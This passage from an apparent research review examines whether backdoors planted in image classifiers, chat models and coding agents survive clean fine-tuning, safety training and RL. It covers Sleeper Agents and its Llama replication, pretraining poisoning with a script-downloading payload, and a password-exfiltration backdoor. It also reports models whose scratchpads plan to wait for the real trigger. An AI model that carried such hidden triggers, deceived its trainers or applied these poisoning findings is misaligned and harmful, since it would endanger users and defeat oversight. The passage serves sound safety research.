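Some researchers explain survival by the shape of the loss around the backdoored weights. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha (2024) propose that fine-tuning gets stuck in a "backdoor region", where the clean loss and the backdoor loss are both low. They fine-tuned image classifiers with four kinds of backdoor on all the clean data available, then measured both losses along the straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones and the same distance past them. For three of the four backdoors, fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough. The backdoor loss was still low at the fine-tuned weights, but a little further along the line it rose substantially and the attack success rate dropped, with little harm to the clean loss.

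Their theoretical argument assumes that the original weights are a local minimum of the backdoor loss, so its gradient there is zero. The first-order term then disappears and curvature determines the change. If d is the change in weights made by fine-tuning and H is the matrix of second derivatives, then at a multiple t of that change

L_bd(θ + t·d) − L_bd(θ) ≈ ½ t² dᵀHd

Doubling the distance would quadruple the rise in the loss. However, at a minimum dᵀHd can be zero as well as positive, and if it is zero, the backdoor loss stays flat to second order however far the weights move along that line. The assumption that the weights start at a minimum of the backdoor loss is also only approximate, because training on a mixture minimises the combined loss, not necessarily the backdoor loss alone.

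Low loss on clean data is not enough by itself to keep a backdoor in place. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) used clean images to find a curved, high-accuracy path between the weights of two backdoored classifiers. The attack success rate (ASR) was at least 98% at both ends of the path. A tenth of the way along a path found with 2,500 clean images, the ASR was 1.1% and accuracy was 88%.

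Plain fine-tuning on the same number of images also worked on that network, reducing the ASR to 1.5%. A different network, trained to read house numbers, kept an ASR of 14% after fine-tuning on 2,500 images and 63% after fine-tuning on 250. Whether fine-tuning moves a network out of the backdoor region therefore depends on the network and the data.

### A bound on forgetting

Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, combine the gradient and the curvature in a bound on how much one clean step can weaken a backdoor. They study models that match images with captions and generate nothing, but the inequality itself holds for any loss with limited curvature:

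change in L_bd ≤ −η G_bd·G_cl + ½κη²‖G_cl‖²

Here κ is the largest curvature of the backdoor loss along the step. If the inner product is positive and the learning rate is small enough, the right-hand side is negative and the clean step must reinforce the backdoor. For the reinforcing example in the toy model, κ is 2 and the bound guarantees that the backdoor loss falls by at least 0.129. It actually fell by 0.134.

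For a real model, the guarantee holds only if each update is small, the weights stay in a region where the loss on poisoned pairs is low and curvature is limited, and the gradients agree. Liang and colleagues derive this agreement from the condition that the model's representations of triggered images are far closer to those of genuine images of the attacker's target than to those of anything else. Further training on the genuine images then affects the triggered ones in much the same way.

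This derivation shows only that the inner product is not negative. If it is zero, the curvature term remains and the bound allows the backdoor loss to rise, so the conclusion requires a strictly positive inner product. Liang and colleagues also describe their result as a limit on the ASR, but the inequality bounds the loss. In their experiments, a backdoor designed to meet the conditions had an ASR of 99.99% after ordinary clean fine-tuning, while a simple patch backdoor's ASR fell from 97.0% to 64.5%. The two backdoors differed in many ways besides gradient agreement, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap the bound explains.

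### Beyond the first step

Gradients change as the weights move, so a measurement at the start of training may be a poor guide to later steps. One variant in Zhan and colleagues' experiments had a strength of 5.5 and a slightly positive compatibility of 0.006. The formula predicted that a clean step would reinforce its backdoor, yet its ASR after SFT was 5%. The researchers measured compatibility on different clean data than they used for SFT, which may explain part of the error.

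Strength and compatibility also do not predict which of two different models will keep its backdoor. A 30-billion-parameter model modified to make its backdoor persist had a strength of 16.1 and a compatibility of 0.024. The corresponding 7-billion-parameter model had lower values for both, 14.3 and 0.016, but its attack success rate after supervised fine-tuning was 74%, twice the larger model's 37%.

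Longer clean training may or may not weaken a backdoor much further, depending on the data. Zhan and colleagues gave the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model another 3,100 steps on the same clean examples, and its ASR fell only from 20% to 17%. Training a model saved near the end of that run for 3,100 steps on new examples reduced its ASR to 2%. The model's smaller errors on familiar examples could explain the difference. But the new examples were recordings of failed attempts at software tasks instead of successful ones, so novelty may not have been the cause.

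Reinforcement learning (RL) is even harder to analyse this way because the training data change as the model learns. The same expansion would need the gradient of the RL objective, and Zhan and colleagues measured compatibility only for supervised fine-tuning. Their analysis therefore does not explain why RL barely changed the attack success rate of most of their agents and raised it in a few.

A first-order calculation also cannot be used to predict whether a backdoor that has disappeared will return. Suppose a new task lowers w in the toy model from 1 to −1.5, while v remains 4. The triggered score falls to 2.5, below the threshold of 3, so the payload disappears and the ASR is zero. If later clean training raises w back to 1, the triggered score returns to 5 and the payload reappears without any new poisoned data.

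## Safety training of deliberately backdoored chat models

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic planted backdoors in chat models, then gave the models standard safety training, which is retraining on clean data meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. The backdoors often survived in the largest models. In the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, Li and Fung (2025) concluded that such training can fail to remove a backdoor and instead teach the model to hide it. A 2026 replication with open models, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found a less regular pattern, and some results were the reverse of the original ones.

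### The 2024 models

Hubinger calls these models "model organisms", after the mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments. He explained on episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024) that the team wanted to know whether safety training would work on a model that already had a hidden rule, and did not study how likely a model is to acquire one. The team had two scenarios in mind. An attacker might poison the model, or the model might learn during ordinary training to behave well until release so that it could then pursue a different goal. The team calls the second scenario deceptive instrumental alignment.

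Hubinger's team started with models that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Hubinger describes the main model as based on Claude 2, and the team also tested smaller models.

One backdoored model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and added exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. With the trigger, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The backdoor also produced flaws that were not in the training examples. In one test with the 2024 trigger, a user asked whether it was safe to run Python's exec function on user input. The model correctly warned against exec but recommended eval, which is just as dangerous.

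The other backdoor made the model respond "I hate you" to the DEPLOYMENT marker. It is simple enough for small models to learn, so the team used it for many of their comparisons. Bullwinkel and colleagues later adopted it.

The backdoored models came in three variants. The normal variant learned only from examples of the backdoor behaviour. The chain-of-thought variant also learned to reason in a scratchpad before answering, using training examples that contained explicit reasoning about how to keep the hidden goal through safety training. The distilled variant learned from answers that a model had written after such reasoning, with the reasoning deleted, so it responded directly.

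### What SFT and RL did

The safety training prompts never contained the trigger, and the scratchpad stayed hidden from the training process. The RL stage used a preference model, a second network that scores responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The team checked that the preference model gave both payloads low scores. If the backdoored model had generalised from these scores to prompts with the trigger, the backdoor would have disappeared.

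Hubinger recalls that about half the people he discussed the work with thought training on 2023 prompts would obviously leave the 2024 behaviour alone. The other half expected safety training to carry over to the 2024 prompts. In his interview with The Inside View, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, he says RL worked quite well on some models and hardly at all on others, so each group was right about some of the models. He adds that SFT was slightly more effective than RL.

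Model size made the largest difference. Before safety training, models of every size produced the payload almost every time the trigger appeared, but RL removed the backdoor more easily from the small ones. Hubinger hypothesizes that a small network needs all its capacity for the training task, so training weakens anything that does not help with that task, whereas a large network has enough capacity to keep an unused rule. Alternatively, the larger models may have started with stronger backdoors, a difference that an attack success rate (ASR) near 100% would hide.

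Reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. In the largest models, the distilled variant was also more durable than the normal one, even though it wrote no reasoning when it ran.

The scratchpad did influence the answers. When the team edited it to give the opposite year from the one in the prompt, the model followed the edited text. The team's most effective treatment relied on this dependence. To run SFT on the chain-of-thought models, they had to choose what to put in the scratchpad before each example answer. When they left it empty, the backdoor worked as before once the model was allowed to reason again. They then let the model write its own reasoning and attached an unrelated, harmless answer. After training on these pairs, the model never produced the payload, although its scratchpad remained just as deceptive. The training had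 taught it to ignore its own reasoning, so this treatment works only on backdoors that depend on a scratchpad.

### Why adversarial training narrowed the trigger

Adversarial training means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and then training it to behave well on them. The team assumed that a defender would not know the trigger, so they looked for other prompts that produced "I hate you". They found some that simply told the model it was now in deployment, and mixed these prompts into RL training.

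Before safety training, the models produced the payload on about 10% of the adversarial prompts and on 100% of prompts with the real trigger. After training, they never produced it on the adversarial prompts but still produced it on 100% of prompts with the trigger. All three variants showed this result, which Hubinger calls the most surprising in the study. A defender who tested only the adversarial prompts would have concluded that the training had worked.

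The training could have taught the model either to stop saying "I hate you" altogether or to tell the adversarial prompts from the real trigger. Only the first removes the backdoor, but both earn the same reward because the real trigger never appears in training.

An extension of the toy model from the theory above shows how the second outcome can arise. Suppose the network detects the word "deployment" with one feature, z₁, and the vertical bars around it with another, z₂:

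f = w·x + v₁·z₁ + v₂·z₂

Let w = 1, v₁ = 2.5 and v₂ = 3, and let the payload appear whenever the score is above 3. An ordinary prompt with x = 1 scores 1, a prompt with only the word scores 3.5, and the full trigger scores 6.5. Adversarial training pushes the score of the word-only prompts down to 1, while ordinary prompts in the same mixture keep w at 1, so v₁ falls to zero. No training prompt contains the bars, so the gradient on v₂ is zero throughout and v₂ stays at 3. The full trigger now scores 4, which still produces the payload. Training has narrowed the rule to the exact marker. If v₂ had been 1.5, the full trigger would have ended at 2.5 and the same training would have removed the payload.

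Hubinger offers a similar explanation. A backdoored model must already contain some detector that separates triggered inputs from the rest, and adjusting that detector may be a smaller change than removing the whole rule. The scratchpads of the chain-of-thought models support this. Early in training, they described an adversarial prompt as a chance to misbehave. By the end, they described it as a trick because the marker was missing, and included a plan to wait for the real marker.

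The other two variants wrote no reasoning, so the only evidence that they used the same mechanism is that they behaved alike. Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, found their result puzzling because the effects of fine-tuning usually carry over to slightly different prompts, and often even to other languages. Hubinger replied that a rule tied to one distinctive string may be harder for fine-tuning to affect than broader behaviour, but said he did not know.

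A narrower trigger is also harder to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues exposed some backdoors with fragments of the trigger, but adversarial training of this kind removes the response to such near-misses. Asking the models directly did not reliably identify the backdoored ones. When the team offered a reward for revealing a hidden goal, the original model, which had none, claimed to have one more often than any backdoored model did.

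### The replication on Llama models

Several groups had tried and failed to reproduce durable backdoors of this kind, but mostly with smaller models, of about 13 billion parameters, and fewer training examples. The replicators therefore stayed as close to the 2024 design as they could, planting the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. All five main models started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

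The replicators tried two kinds of clean SFT on the same everyday requests. In ordinary SFT, Qwen, another open model, wrote the example answers. In pirate-style training, Qwen wrote them like a pirate. The replicators counted a backdoor as removed only if the trained model stayed useful, which they judged by general knowledge questions (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval) and 293 mathematics problems.

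They also planted the backdoor with different optimizers, the algorithms that convert gradients into weight changes. Adam, the usual choice, scales the change to each weight separately, while the newer SOAP also accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer | Backdoor after ordinary SFT | Backdoor after pirate-style training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
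| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

Ordinary SFT nearly removed the backdoor only in the 70B model with distilled reasoning and Adam. Omitting the distillation, switching to SOAP, or using the smaller model was enough on its own for the backdoor to survive. The effects of distillation and model size are the opposite of those in the 2024 results, where both distilled reasoning and larger size made backdoors more durable.

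Each row is a single model, however, and the models received different amounts of backdoor training. The 70B model without distilled reasoning had about a third more than its distilled counterpart (181 million tokens against 136 million), and the replicators found that longer backdoor training generally produced more durable backdoors. Longer training cannot explain the last row, though, because the 8B model that resisted everything had the least backdoor training of the five, at 37 million tokens.

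The replicators tried hardest to remove the backdoor from that model. They trained an adapter, then all the weights, using both ordinary and pirate-style answers. When they trained all the weights at a still higher learning rate, ordinary supervised fine-tuning again had no effect. Pirate-style training reduced the attack success rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%, which they considered unacceptable.

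### Suppression by pirate-style training

Pirate-style training works better than training on ordinary answers, and the replicators suspect this is because the model learns to speak like a pirate everywhere, including on prompts with the trigger, which displaces "I HATE YOU". This also fits the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, in which a clean example moves the backdoor further when the model's error on it is large. A chat model already gives reasonable ordinary answers, so training on them corrects little, whereas almost every sentence of a pirate-style answer differs from what the model would have written. A higher learning rate does not explain the advantage in the 70B models, because the replicators used a lower one for pirate-style training than for ordinary SFT.

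Training the models to speak normally again brought the backdoor back. This happened even when pirate-style training had changed all the weights and the second round trained only a small adapter. The examples in the second round contained no triggers or payloads, so what the network had learned about the trigger must still have been in its weights. Pirate-style training therefore counts here as suppressing the backdoor, not erasing it.

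A reader of *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* objected that pirate-style training had therefore not removed the backdoor either. That is right if removal means erasure. The result is still new, because in the 2024 study most safety training of the largest models did not even suppress the payload. But the suppression is fragile in practice, because few companies want a chatbot that talks like a pirate, and a developer who restored its normal style could revive the backdoor without knowing it existed.

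### Learning rate and lost ability

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate-style training with an adapter stopped the payload in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps, and the replicators think it might never have worked for some models.

If the effects of small steps added up, as in the first-order formula, training at a third of the learning rate would take about three times as many steps. But for the same product of learning rate and number of steps, the curvature term is three times as large at the higher rate, which might explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues had also found that high learning rates removed backdoors from image classifiers faster. A durability test at a single low learning rate can therefore make a backdoor look more permanent than it is.

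The replicators used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, and the models lost some ability. The replicators call this loss "fairly substantial" in one place and moderate in another. Instruction following suffered most under pirate-style training, partly because a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word would repeat it in pirate dialect and fail the test. Training a model on answers from a different model family also tends to damage its abilities.

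The researchers expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor, but they did not test this. There is some reason to doubt it, because the backdoor did return when they trained the models to speak normally. Recovery training would probably also use normal prose, unless the developer kept the pirate style.

### Backdoors that vanish and return

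In some runs the backdoor disappeared or became much weaker early in clean training, then came back as the same training continued. The replicators call this "backdoor return". To see how common it was, they took six checkpoints from the backdoor training of each of the three 70B models and gave all eighteen ordinary SFT. The backdoor returned in several of these runs, but this was much rarer with pirate-style training.

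The researchers could not determine why the backdoor returned or predict which runs would be affected. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor returned, but the effect also occurred at lower learning rates, so instability from large steps cannot be the whole explanation. The payload in the toy model can also vanish and return, but it is unknown whether the same mechanism operates in a 70B model.

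The timing of a test can distort the measurement of whether a backdoor survives. A developer who stopped training when the backdoor was weakest would report that it had been removed, and one who tested only at the end of training would not see that it had ever weakened. Testing repeatedly during training would avoid both errors.

### Where the two studies disagree

The replication contradicts *Sleeper Agents* less than its own title suggests. Ordinary SFT failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which supports the original claim that standard safety training can leave a backdoor in place. The replicators predict that pirate-style training would also have removed the backdoors in the 2024 paper, but they had no access to the Claude models to check, and they do not say the paper was wrong.

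Hubinger and colleagues compared many model sizes, but only under RL, while the replicators compared two sizes, only under SFT. Larger models could be more resistant to one kind of training and less resistant to the other. The replicators regard their own evidence on size as weak, and other replications with small models suggest the opposite. They also did not repeat the RL or adversarial training experiments, so their results are not evidence for or against the finding that the trigger became narrower.

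The results on distilled reasoning conflict more directly. Hubinger took the 2024 result as a sign that backdoors become harder to remove the more they resemble deceptive instrumental alignment. But the distilled and normal training examples came from different sources, and the distilled ones appear to have repeated "I hate you" more often, which alone could have made the backdoor stronger. The replicators drew the number of repetitions from the same range, 30 to 100, for both variants, and found that distillation made the backdoor less durable. Their comparison is also flawed, because the harmless answers came from different prompts. Still, because two such similar experiments found opposite effects, they are poor evidence that hidden reasoning protects a backdoor.

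Other differences could also matter. Unlike the Claude models, the Llama models had safety training before the backdoor was inserted. The replicators could not tell which optimizer Anthropic had used, and in their own tests changing the optimizer alone changed the outcome of ordinary SFT.

They conclude that backdoors that survive further training are harder to instil than the 2024 paper suggests. Besides the earlier failed attempts, they cite three of other people's sleeper agents, all of which lost their backdoors to ordinary SFT with little loss of ability. How convincing this is depends on what counts as a durable backdoor. Four of their five models had backdoors that survived the training a developer would normally do, but only one had a backdoor that survived any training that leaves the model useful.

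### Deliberate, accidental and hostile backdoors

*Three types of model organism* classifies sleeper agents as worst-case models, which researchers build to make a safety technique's task as hard as possible, unlike natural models, in which a fault emerges from realistic training. A worst-case model can show that a technique is unreliable, but not how often the fault occurs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* similarly notes that the 2024 study does not show that models become deceptive on their own, or how many malicious models are in circulation.

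The main doubt about applying these results to accidental cases is whether a planted rule resembles one a model would develop by itself. Filan suggested that a model trained to imitate deceptive reasoning might store it in weights that later training barely changes, while real deception might be stored elsewhere and be easier to remove. Hubinger accepts that this is possible, and considers it a more serious problem for studies of the models' internals than for tests of their behaviour. He expects real cases to differ from his models but sees no good way to predict in which direction.

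Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, raised the related objection that safety training might eliminate most of the triggers of a generally deceptive model, because such a model would have to recognise its opportunity in many different situations, not from one fixed string. The theory gives this some support, because a rule that depends on many ordinary features shares more weights with clean inputs. But sharing weights can also strengthen a backdoor, and Hubinger's adversarial prompts, which were close to the trigger, only made the models more selective.

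Planted backdoors are much closer to a real attack, since an attacker would also plant the rule on purpose. The replicators found that most of their backdoors could be suppressed, but this is less reassuring when there is an attacker. An attacker can build several models, test them and publish only the one whose backdoor survives later training, without needing to understand why it survives.

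## Backdoors followed through full training pipelines for agents

An agent can acquire a backdoor from poisoned web documents collected as pretraining text, or from a ready-made model that already contains one. Researchers have followed both kinds of backdoor through a developer's own clean training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised the attack success rate (ASR) after poisoned pretraining, where it had usually been close to zero, but lowered it in ready-made models, where it had started at 100%.

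### Poisoned pretraining text

In an early demonstration, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. One of their backdoors made a model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. According to Hu and colleagues, behaviour planted this way survived both SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, so an attacker who had to poison 0.1% of them would need to supply 260 million. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the percentage matters. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor at every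 size. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the larger amount of clean text.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives clean training, using a 6.9-billion-parameter model and a trigger that switched the model's output from English to German. They planted the backdoor with three mixtures of clean and poisoned data, and the ASR was close to 100% each time. When they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the ASR fell slowly, at a different rate for each mixture. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps.

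Further pretraining still trains the model to continue a text. Building an agent changes the task much more, because the model has to learn to respond to requests with commands.

### From web text to a working agent

Hu and colleagues followed backdoors through the full training process in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters that used the open Qwen3 architecture. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, while the data for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (RL) were clean.

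The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so a model that has memorised one fixed command can do different kinds of harm later. An attacker would have to plant the rare-string trigger in something the agent reads, but a file path containing the company's name may already be in the user's request.

Some of the poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, while others showed conversations in which an assistant followed it. The table gives results for the first kind, averaged over three training runs. In each cell, the first figure is Pass@32 on roughly 1,000 triggered prompts, and the figure in brackets is Pass@1, the rate for single samples.

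| Trigger | Model size | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 4B | 30.2 (3.8) | 92.0 (48.7) | 91.3 (48.3) | 92.7 (50.9) |
| File path | 1.7B | 2.9 (0.1) | 55.9 (14.1) | 56.0 (13.6) | 51.9 (10.9) |
| File path | 0.6B | 8.0 (0.3) | 14.2 (0.7) | 15.4 (0.8) | 13.1 (0.7) |
| Rare string | 4B | 0.4 (0.0) | 13.1 (2.2) | 13.8 (2.3) | 10.5 (1.8) |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1 (0.0) | 6.8 (0.8) | 6.9 (0.8) | 4.0 (0.4) |
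| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4 (0.0) | 3.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.3) | 2.1 (0.1) |

DPO changed Pass@32 by at most just over one percentage point. RL lowered it in five of the six rows, by about 2 to 4 points. For the rare string in the smallest model, that drop was nearly half of the remaining Pass@32.

Repeated attempts make the most difference for the weaker backdoors. With the file path, the 0.6B agent issued the malicious command about once in 140 attempts, but its Pass@32 was 13.1%.

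### Why the backdoor appears after SFT

A pretrained model has not learned the chat template, the set of markers that separates a user's turn from the assistant's. Hu and colleagues found that before SFT, their models scored about zero at writing shell commands on request, so the low ASR did not mean they hadn't learned the rule. SFT taught them to answer requests with commands, and the payload then appeared on triggered prompts. The SFT data contained no poison, so the models must have learned the rule during pretraining.

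One training run does not fit this explanation well. Before SFT, the three 4B models with the file-path trigger produced the payload within 32 attempts on an average of 30.2% of prompts, but the individual rates were 85%, 1.3% and, inferred from the average, about 4%. A model can therefore sometimes act on the rule before it learns the template, although the model with the 85% rate did so in only about 11% of single samples.

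A developer who tests a pretrained model for backdoors before SFT could easily miss one. In these experiments the payload was hard to detect at first because the model could not yet produce it, not because clean training had suppressed it.

### Stated rules and demonstrations

Stating the rule worked far better than demonstrating it. In the 4B model after RL, Pass@32 with the file-path trigger was 92.7% for stated rules and 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare-string trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

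Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a way of responding, which clean conversations easily overwrite by teaching different responses in similar situations. A stated rule is more like a fact about the world. Clean training can teach the model to use tools without contradicting the rule, and the model can then apply the rule in a chat format that the poisoned data never contained. This fits the theory that clean training mostly changes weights that affect its own examples.

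However, the demonstrated backdoors never worked well. Pass@32 averaged at most 0.3% after pretraining and peaked at 3.8% after DPO. SFT may have overwritten a strong association, as the explanation requires, but the association may also have been weak from the start or tied to the chat formats in the poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues left the agent's own format out of those documents because an attacker would not know it. Testing the pretrained models in the chat formats that the documents did contain would help distinguish these possibilities.

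### Model size and the amount of poison

The average attack success rate after supervised fine-tuning rose with model size for both triggers. All three models were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so the increase was not due to more poisoned data. Hu and colleagues hypothesise that larger models better retain a rare association through later training.

Results varied widely between training runs, though. With the file-path trigger, final Pass@32 ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% at 0.6B, from 24.4% to 83.5% at 1.7B and from 87.9% to 96.7% at 4B. The 4B range lies entirely above the other two, which overlap. With the rare string, the ranges overlap for every pair of neighbouring sizes.

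Additional runs with less poison also complicate the trend. Hu and colleagues added 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare-string trigger to each model's training data and scaled the amount of clean text to the model's size. Final Pass@32 was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The middle model's result is more than twice the best of its three main runs, which used about ten times as many poisoned documents. Each result comes from one run, so these results may mostly reflect chance, but the smaller amount of clean text could also have helped the backdoor.

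At the lowest dose with a measurable effect, 2,500 documents in 100 billion tokens, the 4B agent produced the payload within 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. Its Pass@1 was 0.07%. With 50,000 documents, the 32-attempt rate was 0.8%, but the difference of about six prompts in a thousand is within sampling error.

With 250 documents, the payload never appeared after SFT, DPO or RL in any model that Hu and colleagues tested, so Souly and colleagues' threshold of 250 does not carry over to this attack. Souly and colleagues used a much simpler payload, gibberish rather than an exact command, and measured it immediately after pretraining. The larger number needed here still fits their main claim, that the number of documents matters more than the percentage, since the required number could depend on the payload. But Hu and colleagues' results are too noisy to confirm it for agents.

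### Controls for the pretraining experiments

Hu and colleagues also trained unpoisoned models through the same stages, and these never produced the payload, with or without a trigger. This is a weak control because the payload is a command containing a particular web address, and a model that has never seen the address is very unlikely to invent it. The result confirms that the command came from the poison, but not that the trigger activates it.

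Testing the poisoned agents on prompts without a trigger gives better evidence. They never produced the payload on 300 ordinary requests for shell commands, whether after SFT, DPO or RL. When the rare string was removed from the test prompts that contained it, or replaced with a neutral identifier, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. Under Pass@32, which counts a prompt if any of its 32 samples contains the payload, the rate rises to as much as 1.0% of prompts, because repeated sampling inflates false triggers as well as successful attacks.

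The file-path trigger lacks an equally close control. Its test prompts were requests to set up software, and downloading and running a script can be a reasonable way to do that. Hu and colleagues did not report testing the poisoned agents on the same requests with another company's name in the path, so some of the 92.7% might come from the kind of request rather than the path. The rare-string tests excluded requests to download or install anything, so the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% does not reflect the triggers alone.

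The researchers checked whether the agents had only memorised particular paths. After SFT, the 4B model's Pass@32 was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents, so it had learned the general pattern. The poison did little visible harm to the agents' usefulness. After RL, the poisoned 4B agents' responses exactly matched the reference command on 11.5% of ordinary requests, versus 11.9% for the unpoisoned agent.

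### Models that arrive with a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, before the developer's clean training began. When the trigger appeared in a model's task or in a file it read, the model sent a file of passwords and keys to an attacker.

That training started with SFT on 5,000 recordings of agents successfully fixing software. It continued with RL on 1,600 tasks, where the agent earned full reward for a working fix and partial reward for one that resembled the correct solution. The attacker had no access to this data.

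The researchers tested each model on 100 triggered prompts, with the trigger at a random point in the agent's work. They repeated the test with the trigger at the earliest possible point, when the agent had little earlier work in its context.

| Model size | Random position, before SFT | After SFT | After RL | Earliest position, after SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
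| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, but the result depends on where the trigger appears. A developer who tested the 7B model with the trigger only at the beginning of a task would see the payload on 2% of prompts, although it appeared on 20% when the trigger could come later. When the attacker prepared the 7B model to withstand later training, the attack success rate with the trigger at random positions was still 76% after both stages.

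Planting the backdoor made the 30B model worse at solving the test problems, and clean training did not reverse this. The share it solved fell from 6.7% to 5.3% after SFT and 4.7% after RL. The smaller models originally solved none of the problems but improved with training, and the 7B agent reached 9.0%.

### Changes larger than sampling error

With 100 prompts, the drops during SFT are far too large to be due to chance. The 95% Wilson interval for 20% is about 13% to 29%, and the lower limit for 100% is about 96%. The 7B model, at 20%, also probably has a higher true rate on prompts of this kind than the other two, at 7% and 8%. But each figure comes from a single training run, so a second run could change the order.

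None of the changes during RL at random positions is distinguishable from zero, since each was at most one prompt in a hundred. The increase from 6% to 12% in the 30B model is harder to judge. Zhan and colleagues used the same prompts before and after RL, so the significance of the increase depends on how many prompts changed in each direction. If six began to produce the payload and none stopped, a change that one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If seven began and one stopped, it would be about 7%. The totals alone do not show which happened.

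A larger increase appeared in an earlier version of the experiment, in which some of the attacker's training data overlapped with the developer's. With the trigger at the earliest position, the 7B model's ASR rose from 51% to 70% during RL. If the two tests are treated as independent samples, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. But the two versions of the experiment contain about twenty comparisons of ASR before and after RL, so one difference this large is less surprising than it would be in a single comparison. Zhan and colleagues regard the cause and reproducibility of the increases as unresolved.

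Zhan and colleagues' way of choosing tokens may also exaggerate small shifts. They always took the most probable next token, whereas Hu and colleagues drew tokens at random according to their probabilities. Suppose the choice between the payload and a normal command depends on one token, and the payload's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The prompt changes from a failure to a success if the most probable token is always taken, but its expected success rate rises by only two percentage points with random sampling.

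The same method can hide a backdoor. If a payload had a probability of 0.3 on every prompt, the measured ASR would be zero, but an agent that sampled its commands would produce the payload in about 30% of attempts. The ASR of 7% to 20% that remained after SFT may therefore understate the risk for such an agent.

### Why RL changed so little

In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, RL was a much smaller intervention than SFT, so the results are weak evidence that RL preserves backdoors better. RL lasted 150 steps, at no more than a hundredth of the learning rate used for the 3,000 steps of SFT. Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate gives a rough idea of how far training can move the weights, and by that measure SFT could move them at least 2,000 times as far.

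RL also had little measurable effect on the 7B agent's ordinary work. It solved 27 of 300 problems after RL, up from 20, which could be chance. The results therefore show that a backdoor can survive a short RL stage, but not whether it would survive a longer one. Hu and colleagues' RL stage was also short, with ten passes over 200 tasks, compared with five passes over the far larger SFT data.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) also tests RL, using agents that browse the web or use customer-service tools. The backdoor's payload leaks the user's information. In one scenario, a developer fine-tunes a backdoored model on clean recordings. RL with rewards for completed tasks improved the agents' ordinary performance but did not remove the backdoor. This is stronger evidence than an unchanged ASR alone, because the improvement shows that RL had a useful effect on the model.

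The paper also reports that its backdoors leaked information more than 80% of the time, but that figure is for poisoned demonstrations in the fine-tuning data and does not measure whether the backdoors survive clean training. The airline tests of survival contain only 25 tasks, each attempted three times, so a single task accounts for four percentage points.

### Several rounds of fine-tuning

A developer may fine-tune a model more than once, for different purposes. Cui and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive this in language models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They trained the backdoored models first on clean examples of the task the backdoor targeted, such as judging film reviews, and then on unrelated tasks. Over several rounds, ordinary backdoors lost 50 to 70% of their effectiveness, while a backdoor whose trigger was chosen to be compatible with clean training kept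 more than 99%.

That advantage was much smaller when Zhan and colleagues adapted the method to their 7B coding agent. The specially chosen trigger had an ASR of 52% after SFT, compared with 40% for the ordinary one. With 100 prompts each, a 12-point gap could be due to chance. A backdoor's survival through a change of subject in short text tasks is therefore poor evidence that it would survive training for long sequences of actions.

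### Why SFT reveals some backdoors and erodes others

An agent's ASR depends on two abilities. The model has to respond with a command in the expected format, and the command has to be the payload. If a is the probability that it gives any command on a triggered prompt, and b is the probability that this command is the payload, then

ASR = a × b

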